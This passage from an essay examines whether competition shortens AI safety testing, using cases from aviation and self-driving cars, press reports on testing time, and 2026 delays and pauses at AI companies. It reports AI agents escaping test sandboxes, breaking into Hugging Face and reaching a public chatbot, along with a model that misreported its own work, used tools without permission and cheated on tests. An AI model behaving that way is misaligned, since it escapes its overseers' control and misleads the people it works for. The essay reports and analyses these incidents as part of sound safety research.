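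The investigation cannot show how Boeing would have tested the MAX if Airbus had not been ahead. In its overall verdict, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed mistaken technical assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by managers and very poor oversight by the regulator. Engineers can make mistaken assumptions even without a deadline. The majority party's staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan".

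Crash investigations also have a more general weakness, because they start only after a disaster. Programmes that were just as rushed but produced safe planes do not get 18-month inquiries. Evidence of pressure at Boeing can therefore show how pressure may have caused harm, but not how often it does.

### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

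Uber employed a safety driver to sit in the car and take over if the software failed. Fortune (2019) reports that the driver was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

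Uber's cut from two safety drivers to one fits what the argument about competition predicts, and several companies were competing to build self-driving cars at the time. In its official statement of the cause, the NTSB blamed the safety driver for not watching the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately and supervising its drivers poorly, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture, and criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests. The statement did not mention competition or a deadline. A company may also cut a job to save money, or because its managers have come to trust the software too much. The case is good evidence that Uber gave safety a low priority, but not that competition was the reason.

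Uber later told the NTSB that its improved software would have recognised Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the company was able to fix the original weakness, and did so after her death.

### What carries over to AI companies

Like the scientists, AI companies gain by being first and often don't know how close their rivals are, and outsiders can see some measures of the quality of their work. Public scores did not stop the scientists from rushing, so publishing safety results will probably not be enough to stop AI companies from rushing if customers still choose the newest or most capable model.

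The effect of competition may also differ between kinds of test. Customers notice everyday faults such as wrong answers, but they have less reason to reward tests for dangers that mainly threaten other people. They may even dislike safeguards that result from those tests if the safeguards block legitimate requests, much as drivers dislike strict inspections. Competition could therefore improve testing for everyday faults while weakening it for the worst dangers. A company's total spending on tests would not show that difference.

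The evidence from garages also suggests that the design of a test matters when competition is strong. AI developers usually decide which tests to run and on which version of a model, and external evaluators depend on them for access. Developers therefore have more discretion than a mechanic had when testing a newer car. Fixed rules about what to test and when might reduce the influence of competition, even if the number of competitors stays the same.

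An additional rival made less difference to a testing station that already had several. Bennett and colleagues estimate that the first rival had about three times the average effect, and that pass rates stopped clearly rising after the fifth. This fits the mathematical models of races, which mostly agree that going from one competitor to two is dangerous but disagree about the effect of adding more. Several leading AI developers already compete, so losing or gaining one might change little.

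The size of these effects does not carry over to AI companies. A garage that passes one dirty car faces almost no risk, while a single disaster could ruin an AI company, which gives its leaders a much stronger reason to be careful. Journalists, governments and investors also watch a handful of AI developers far more closely than anyone watches thousands of garages.

The other industries, however, had powerful regulators. Boeing could not sell the MAX without a certificate, and a drug company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it. New York audited its test stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010, each at least once, and revoked 66 licences. Competition still affected the results. The new state laws on AI in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so AI testing has less protection from competitive pressure.

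Repairs are harder to compare, because an AI company can fix only some problems after release. Scientists could replace a poor protein structure, and software companies could send out a fix. An AI company can update a model that runs on its own computers, and one that expects to do so may sensibly release it with less testing. But it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and an update cannot undo a serious attack that someone has carried out with the model's help.

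To repeat Hill and Stein's comparison in AI, researchers would need a developer that trains models as powerful as the leading companies' but, like a structural-genomics group, gains little from being first. They could then see whether that developer tests its most important models more thoroughly than its competitors test theirs. None of the leading companies fits this description, because they all sell their models.

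## Reported cuts in testing time at AI companies

Leading AI companies do not publish logs of the hours they spend testing each model, so outsiders rely on leaks to journalists, claims in lawsuits and what external evaluators write about their own work. Most of the leaks concern OpenAI. This may be because it tests less than its competitors, or because more of its current and former employees talk to reporters.

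### GPT-4o and Google's event in May 2024

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported that year that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week. Three people said anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

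A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the model was ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

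The one-week figure covers only the tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. OpenAI says that more than 70 external experts also helped to assess the model, and that it used weaknesses they found in earlier versions to design further tests.

OpenAI clearly shortened the tests, but the results might still have affected the release. In April, the preparedness team and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which version the company released, though apparently not the release date. Staff expected the model to pass, so the fallback plan was never really tried. The team also warned the advisers who review test results that they would have little time to analyse them, which suggests that the schedule weakened the review as well as the tests.

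The public report was late too. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, about twelve weeks after the launch.

The Washington Post did not link the launch date to any competitor, but a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine does. Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on May 14, moved GPT-4o's launch forward from later in the year to May 13, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

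If proven, this allegation would be close to ideal evidence for the whole argument, because it would connect a rival's launch date to a shortened test. But the lawsuit does not independently confirm the testing time. The family attributes the one-week figure to "reports" and repeats the Washington Post's quotation about the launch party. The claim that OpenAI had originally planned months of evaluation does not appear in the Post's article. A later suit, the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), makes the same allegation with the same quotation, so it adds little evidence.

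OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is to blame for Raine's death. It told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The tests that took one week covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Another month of those tests might have revealed nothing about how the model behaves over months of conversation with a teenager in distress.

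### Days instead of months for o3

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4, launched in 2023, was tested for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless".

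The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the sources as saying that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) mentions new Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. No single rival launch explains the timing, and general competitive pressure of this kind is harder to check than a reaction to a particular event.

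The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change. Six months seems to be the whole testing period for GPT-4, whereas "days" is how long particular testers had with o3. OpenAI may also have spent some of those six months developing tests it could reuse. A fair comparison would use the total hours spent testing each model, but nobody has published either number.

Still, the lost time may have mattered. TechBriefly reports that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only two months into testing. Testers with a few days would have needed much faster methods to find them. This is one recollection about one old model, but unlike most reports about short tests, it directly addresses whether they miss hazards.

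The Financial Times' sources also said that testers had fewer resources. To learn the worst that a model could do, testers can fine-tune it, which means giving it extra training on dangerous material, as a determined attacker might. This requires special datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to running such tests for misuse such as developing biological weapons, but The Decoder reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, described how a fine-tuned GPT-4o did on one biological task and gave no such results for any newer model.

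Four days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. Haste may not explain that change. One safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, partly because the risk is hard to measure before people use a model.

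Another complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", which are snapshots of an unfinished model. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If that is true, testing a checkpoint misses little, but outsiders would need test results from both versions to verify the claim.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI attributed much of the time saved to automated tests. It also said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests and that it follows best practice.

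METR, an outside evaluator, supported part of the story on the record. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, and that it expected the model could score higher with more effort. This is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because METR put its name to it and explained what the short test might have missed. But an outside evaluator cannot know whether OpenAI was in a hurry because of its rivals.

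### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

It is much clearer which rival release preceded GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and said OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

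OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward because of pressure from competitors, according to sources cited in The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. OpenAI executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer and business products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week.

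OpenAI also said that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, notes that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman's memo. The model may still have been unfinished at the time of Google's launch, about two weeks before the memo. The customers, companies such as Shopify and Zoom, were checking how well the model did their work, not whether it was dangerous.

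Some OpenAI employees reportedly asked for GPT-5.2 to be released later. They wanted more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* and IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, although headlines about a rushed launch make this sound like a dispute over safety.

None of these reports states how long OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 for dangers, so the case does not clearly show any of the five signs of a lower priority. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. If the company did bring the launch forward by a week or two, it might have cut tests, or it might only have shortened a finished model's wait for release.

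The episode is better evidence that OpenAI feared falling behind than that it gave safety testing a lower priority. Simo described a code red as a way to decide which work the company can "deprioritize", and the reports list advertising, but not safety, among the work it put off. The phrase is also less alarming than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had used it several times before to focus on a single goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

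### How much time and access external evaluators get

By the summer of 2026, complaints about short tests extended well beyond one model. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published that July, some evaluators said they now had far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and the company capped how much they could use it. An evaluator can reach that cap before the test period ends, so the length of a test can overstate how much testing took place.

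Evaluators sometimes publish how long they had to test a model. The blogger miclchen collected several of these statements in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The table adds METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Evaluator | Time the evaluator had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
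| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which studies biological risks | Eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | Ten business days |

These figures come from two organisations that test for different dangers, so they are not good evidence of a steady decline. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also an update to a model METR had already studied. METR's own testing periods fell from three weeks to two and then stayed at two.

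The testing period for GPT-5 also suggests that the complaints of April 2025 do not apply to every later release. METR received a first version of the model on July 10, four weeks before launch, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, six days before launch. Six days is enough time to add a safeguard or postpone a launch, though probably not to retrain a model. OpenAI may have started giving testers more time after the bad publicity over o3, or it may allow more time for major new models than for lesser ones.

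Evaluators need to test the version the public will use, and more time does not help if they can't. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined GPT-5.5 before release but could not properly test whether the final version of its safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Testing an unfinished version is a serious problem here because a small change to a safeguard can decide whether an attack succeeds. The case does not by itself show that OpenAI was rushing to beat a rival.

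Access has improved in some respects. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the final model, another version that it calls "railfree", and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report before publication.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says many of these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. An evaluator that complains too much about a short test may not get to test the next model. Published complaints may therefore understate the problem, and an evaluator's silence is poor evidence that it had enough time.

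Rivalry between companies is one cause of the pressure on testing time, but better models are also harder to test. As models improve, they reach the top scores on existing tests, and harder tests cost more to build and run. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, which would require models to exploit serious, undisclosed flaws. To do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators would face these difficulties even if only one company made advanced AI, though faster releases leave less time to deal with them.

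Some evaluators want outside testing to happen earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer sees it. OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test the week before the Axios article. Earlier tests would also ease the pressure in the last few days before a launch, but they would make it more important to repeat key tests on the final version.

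### Missing and late reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model, meaning one at the highest level of capability. They found that other companies had also failed to publish safety reports or had taken months to do so.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first made the model available in March 2025. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August.

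A missing report does not prove that tests were skipped, because a company may finish its tests and take weeks to write them up. Goldman and Kahn also do not connect the absence of a report for GPT-4.1 with any rival's launch. A late report does show that the company would not hold the product back until outsiders could read about its risks. OpenAI, for example, published the system card for GPT-4o almost three months after the public began using the model.

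Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were launching models without documents they had promised, and that "voluntary commitments only go so far". Bogen thought companies' definitions of a "frontier" model made this worse by giving them an excuse to publish nothing about powerful new models.

The timing of safety reports has since improved. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5 on the day it released the model in August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report no later than the release. The law does not set a minimum length for testing, so a company can publish its report on time after very little testing.

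### How much automation explains

OpenAI's main defence is that automation has made testing much faster. This is true of some tests, and a company can reuse an automated test for every later model.

AI systems can also design and analyse tests, though it is hard to say how much time this saves. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. A threefold speedup in safety testing would cut six months of work to two months, which is still far more than a few days. Cutting it to one week would require a speedup of about 26 times. The agents available when OpenAI tested o3, in early 2025, were also much weaker than those of September 2026.

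A company can also save time by having more people work at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o when it hired evaluators in several cities. Ten testers can try ten times as many attacks in a week as one can, but they can't so easily replace a tester who notices something odd, thinks about it and comes back with a better idea. Some of the slow discoveries about GPT-4 may have been made this way.

The best evidence against the automation defence is that work that depends on experts also seems to have shrunk. Around the time of o3, sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI had not run fine-tuning tests on its newest models and was giving fewer resources and less time to reducing risks. With GPT-4o, however, OpenAI spent heavily on human evaluators despite the short schedule.

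Some evidence suggests that OpenAI later tested more. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* quotes the company as writing that its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 had been "more intensive than for any earlier release" and would continue during a limited preview. This is OpenAI's own description, and "intensive" could refer to computing power or expert time. But if it is accurate, testing has not shrunk with every release.

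Frequent releases are another possible explanation for shorter tests. A company that launches a model every month can't spend six months testing each one unless many tests overlap. It may do as much testing in a year as before but divide it among more models, each of which differs less from the last. That could be sensible. However, companies release models so often partly because their rivals do, so competition might shorten tests by speeding up releases, even if nobody decides to cut testing.

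The leaks are also a biased sample, because people who think they had too little time have more reason to call a journalist than people who had plenty. Eight complaints can show that a problem existed at OpenAI, but not how many testers shared it.

### How researchers could measure the effect of a rival's launch

Companies could largely settle whether competition shortens safety testing by recording the hours they spend on it and comparing the records before and after rivals launch new models. A rival's launch date usually has little to do with how dangerous a company's own model is, so if testing shrinks whenever a rival launches, the model itself is unlikely to be the reason.

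The company would first write down how much testing it plans for each model, preferably before training ends and before it hears of any rival's plans. It would then log the hours that people actually spend. For a model with P planned hours and A actual hours, the share of testing that the company cut is

c = (P − A) / P

Researchers would average the cut in testing, c, across models that were due for testing when a rival launched something comparable, then subtract the average for the other models. Suppose a company plans 1,000 hours of expert red teaming for every model, and completes an average of 900 hours when no rival launches and 700 when one does. The average cuts are 10% and 30%, so a rival's launch is associated with an extra cut of 20 percentage points.

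Researchers would have to define the testing period by the original plan. A company that cut its tests short might finish before the rival's launch, and a study based on the actual period would wrongly count its model as one that faced no rival. Researchers would also need to record when the company learned of the rival's plans. If the allegation about GPT-4o is true, OpenAI reacted to Google's event before it happened, so a study that counted competition only from the day of the event would miss the effect.

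The log should record human hours separately from automated tests, because automation could explain a fall in total hours but not a fall in expert work that happens only when rivals launch. It should also record the computing power used, the version tested and any decision to delay.

The main difficulty is the number of releases. A common rule of thumb for the number of models needed in each group is

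n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is how much the cuts normally vary from model to model (their standard deviation) and δ is the difference that researchers want to be able to detect. With a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and a difference of 20, they would need about 36 models in each group, or 72 in all. They would probably have to combine records from several companies over a few years, and allow for each company's usual habits.

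Researchers could also follow each model for six months after its release and count the serious problems that testers had missed. If models with larger cuts in testing time had more of these problems, that would support the claim that hurried testing misses dangers. Researchers would have to adjust for how widely each model is used, because users will find more of the faults in a popular one.

Companies have little reason to publish such records, since a bad result could help people suing them. An auditor or regulator could collect the records in confidence and publish only the combined results. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 might be able to see them, but someone would still have to require companies to keep them.

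## Cases where AI companies waited

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each kept a working model off the market, and each also stopped training while its rivals continued. This refutes the simplest form of the claim, that companies afraid of falling behind never accept a delay. How far it counts against a more careful version depends on why each company delayed and what it gave up, and most of that information comes from the companies themselves.

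### Anthropic's four months with Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not offer one to the public until June. In the meantime, it let a few partners use them to improve defences against cyberattacks. Dario Amodei gave this account in an October post on X, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic was worried about this skill at hacking, so it gave the model to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, could strengthen their code before attackers had anything similar. WaveSpeed quotes the company as saying it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", though it hoped to offer models of the same class eventually. According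 to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

The public version, Fable 5, came out on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes its main new protection, which redirects risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can't do the dangerous work. Anthropic accepted that this would also redirect some legitimate requests at first.

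Anthropic planned this caution. When it first previewed the models, it said that wider access would depend on good enough safeguards. It later acted on what it had learned about the model, rather than in response to an attack.

How much Anthropic lost by waiting is harder to establish. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. But safety accounted for less than the full four months, because Anthropic would have spent some weeks testing and preparing any new model. The company may also have spent some of that time improving the product, since it released Fable 5 and not the Preview. The delay did no obvious damage to Anthropic's accounts, and the company was growing fast enough to afford it. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, most of which had passed before Fable 5 went on sale, though it might have grown faster with a Mythos-class model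 to sell.

The wait gave defenders a short head start. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### The critic Amodei was answering

Amodei wrote the post in reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Their argument began with a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a somewhat sensational Chinese article, reports that Calvin and other policy researchers believed Anthropic was promoting the bill. They thought it would weaken stricter state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to halt dangerous AI. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that looked like racing, including a $500 billion deal for computing power, giving Claude 26% of the company's internal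 research and development tasks, and quietly changing its safety commitments.

Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. These included holding back Mythos, turning away firms under Chinese control and playing a part in California's safety law, SB 53. Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that rivals sometimes cite them to win customers. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

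Both lists could be accurate. A company can spend heavily to get ahead and then give up part of its lead to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts roughly this, since the leader in that model can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", relies on setting an example that other companies feel they have to match, and he says it works best for the company in front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits to "a real tension" here, because being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

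Mowshowitz (2026) is less impressed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

### OpenAI's first training pause

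For two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company paused because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and because early evidence from tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold when the company published the statement.

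OpenAI used the time to cut risky work off from the internet and extend its monitoring. It now expects staff to pause the activity that set off a serious alarm if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring alone needs about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI says the tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no overall figure.

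OpenAI also acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. The company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. So OpenAI paid for fuller protection only after its agents had broken into another company, when the expense was much easier to justify to staff and investors. It is unknown whether competition explains the earlier gap in monitoring.

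The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. By September 11 the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, which used so much computing power that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). When computing power is this scarce, pausing training can cost a company less, because it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers.

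Anthropic slowed down at about the same time. It had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models escaped test environments and reached real systems. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Fortune (2026) notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. If investors and customers reward that appearance, a pause does a company less commercial harm than it seems to. The harm is also smaller when its main rival is pausing.

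### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused a second time after another incident. On September 20, an agent it was training to look up information got past the controls on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models or letting them use tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An automatic alarm had gone off within 15 minutes, 北京商报 reports, and OpenAI decided not to restart the training run involved. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running.

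The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). The company stopped work even though it considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, so over the summer it may have become quicker to stop.

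While that pause was still in force, OpenAI also called off the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had aimed to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead.

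GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest of these cases of test results stopping a release. In 2025, when companies could not rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons, they added safeguards and launched anyway. OpenAI apparently had no quick remedy for GPT-6.1 Astra, and it abandoned the launch. This was a more capable model, so OpenAI was not using safety as an excuse to drop a weak one.

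However, the faults were ones that paying customers would notice. A business that gives work to an AI agent doesn't want the agent to lie about what it did or to use services it was never told to use. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail (quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back even if nobody else was at risk. The Mythos delay is better evidence that a company will wait to protect strangers, because a customer who uses a model for hacking harms other people.

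OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when companies were under pressure to answer for how people might abuse their models. This scrutiny may also have made cancelling the launch more attractive, though it doesn't cast doubt on the test results.

Other experts approved of the decision but not of how it was made. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" but said that outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it, and that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

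### Delays without an incident

In November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible worry about one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

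This is the purest case of planned caution, and also one of the hardest to verify. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't tell whether training would otherwise have started six weeks earlier. Large training runs also start late for ordinary reasons, such as delayed chip deliveries.

Anthropic has also adopted an experimental rule that could put it at a greater disadvantage over time. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic is deliberately giving up some of the advantage of using a model internally before its public release.

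A company can also weaken a product instead of delaying it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was far better at hacking than the previous one. The sacrifice was real but small, and it did not require Moonshot to let a rival go first.

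### What the cases have in common

| What the company held back | For how long | Planned, or a response to an incident? | Cost, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models | About four months | Planned | "A significant chunk" of its lead |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | Both | "Great cost and delays" to research, including the cost of new security |
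| OpenAI's work on its most capable models | 11 days | Response to an incident | "A real competitive cost" |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Response to internal tests | No figure |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Planned | A "very substantial" delay |

None of these companies has published an estimate of how much money or how many customers it lost by waiting. The losses may have been small, in which case the delays are weak evidence of how a company behaves when it stands to lose a lot by waiting.

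In most of the cases, the company had concrete evidence of the danger, because either an agent had already broken out of its test environment or testers had a result that was hard to dispute. Anthropic found in one test that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in Windows. An executive who wants to wait can show colleagues a result like that. Cautious staff have much less evidence to show for dangers that testers can't yet measure well, so companies may be more likely to wait because a model can hack than because, say, it might slowly manipulate its users.

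The companies also had ways to limit the damage that waiting did to their business. Anthropic believed it was months ahead with Mythos, and its partners could use the model while everyone else waited. OpenAI kept selling its existing models through both pauses, and already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it cancelled the successor. No case here involves a struggling company that held back its only competitive product. The fear of falling behind should be strongest in such a company, as it was among New York's new testing stations, which reacted most sharply to nearby rivals.

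The summer's incidents also seem to have changed attitudes inside the companies. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader change in how AI labs thought about developing more powerful models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). If so, the delays of August and September may reflect that summer's events more than companies' normal behaviour. The six-week delay to pretraining suggests that the change lasted into the autumn, at least at Anthropic.

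Even the people who ordered these delays think competition makes waiting harder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Altman and Brockman have called for common safety standards, partly so that more cautious companies don't lose out to their rivals, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI would both benefit from rules that slowed their competitors, so they have an interest in making these statements. But the statements are consistent with the view that a company can feel competitive pressure and still resist it for a few weeks or months.

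### Why the public hears about delays

Companies have good reasons to announce that they waited for the sake of safety and to keep quiet about tests they cut short. The public mostly learns about delays from press releases and essays by chief executives, and about shortened tests from leaks. Counting the known cases of each would therefore be misleading.

Suppose that companies delay D releases for safety and shorten the tests of C others. If they announce a share a of the delays, and a share l of the shortened tests leaks out, then the ratio of delays to cuts that the public hears about is

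(D × a) / (C × l)

Suppose there are 5 delays and 20 shortened tests (these numbers are invented). If companies announce 80% of the delays and 10% of the shortened tests leak, the public hears of 4 delays and 2 shortened tests. Delays then look twice as common as shortened tests, when shortened tests are actually four times as common.

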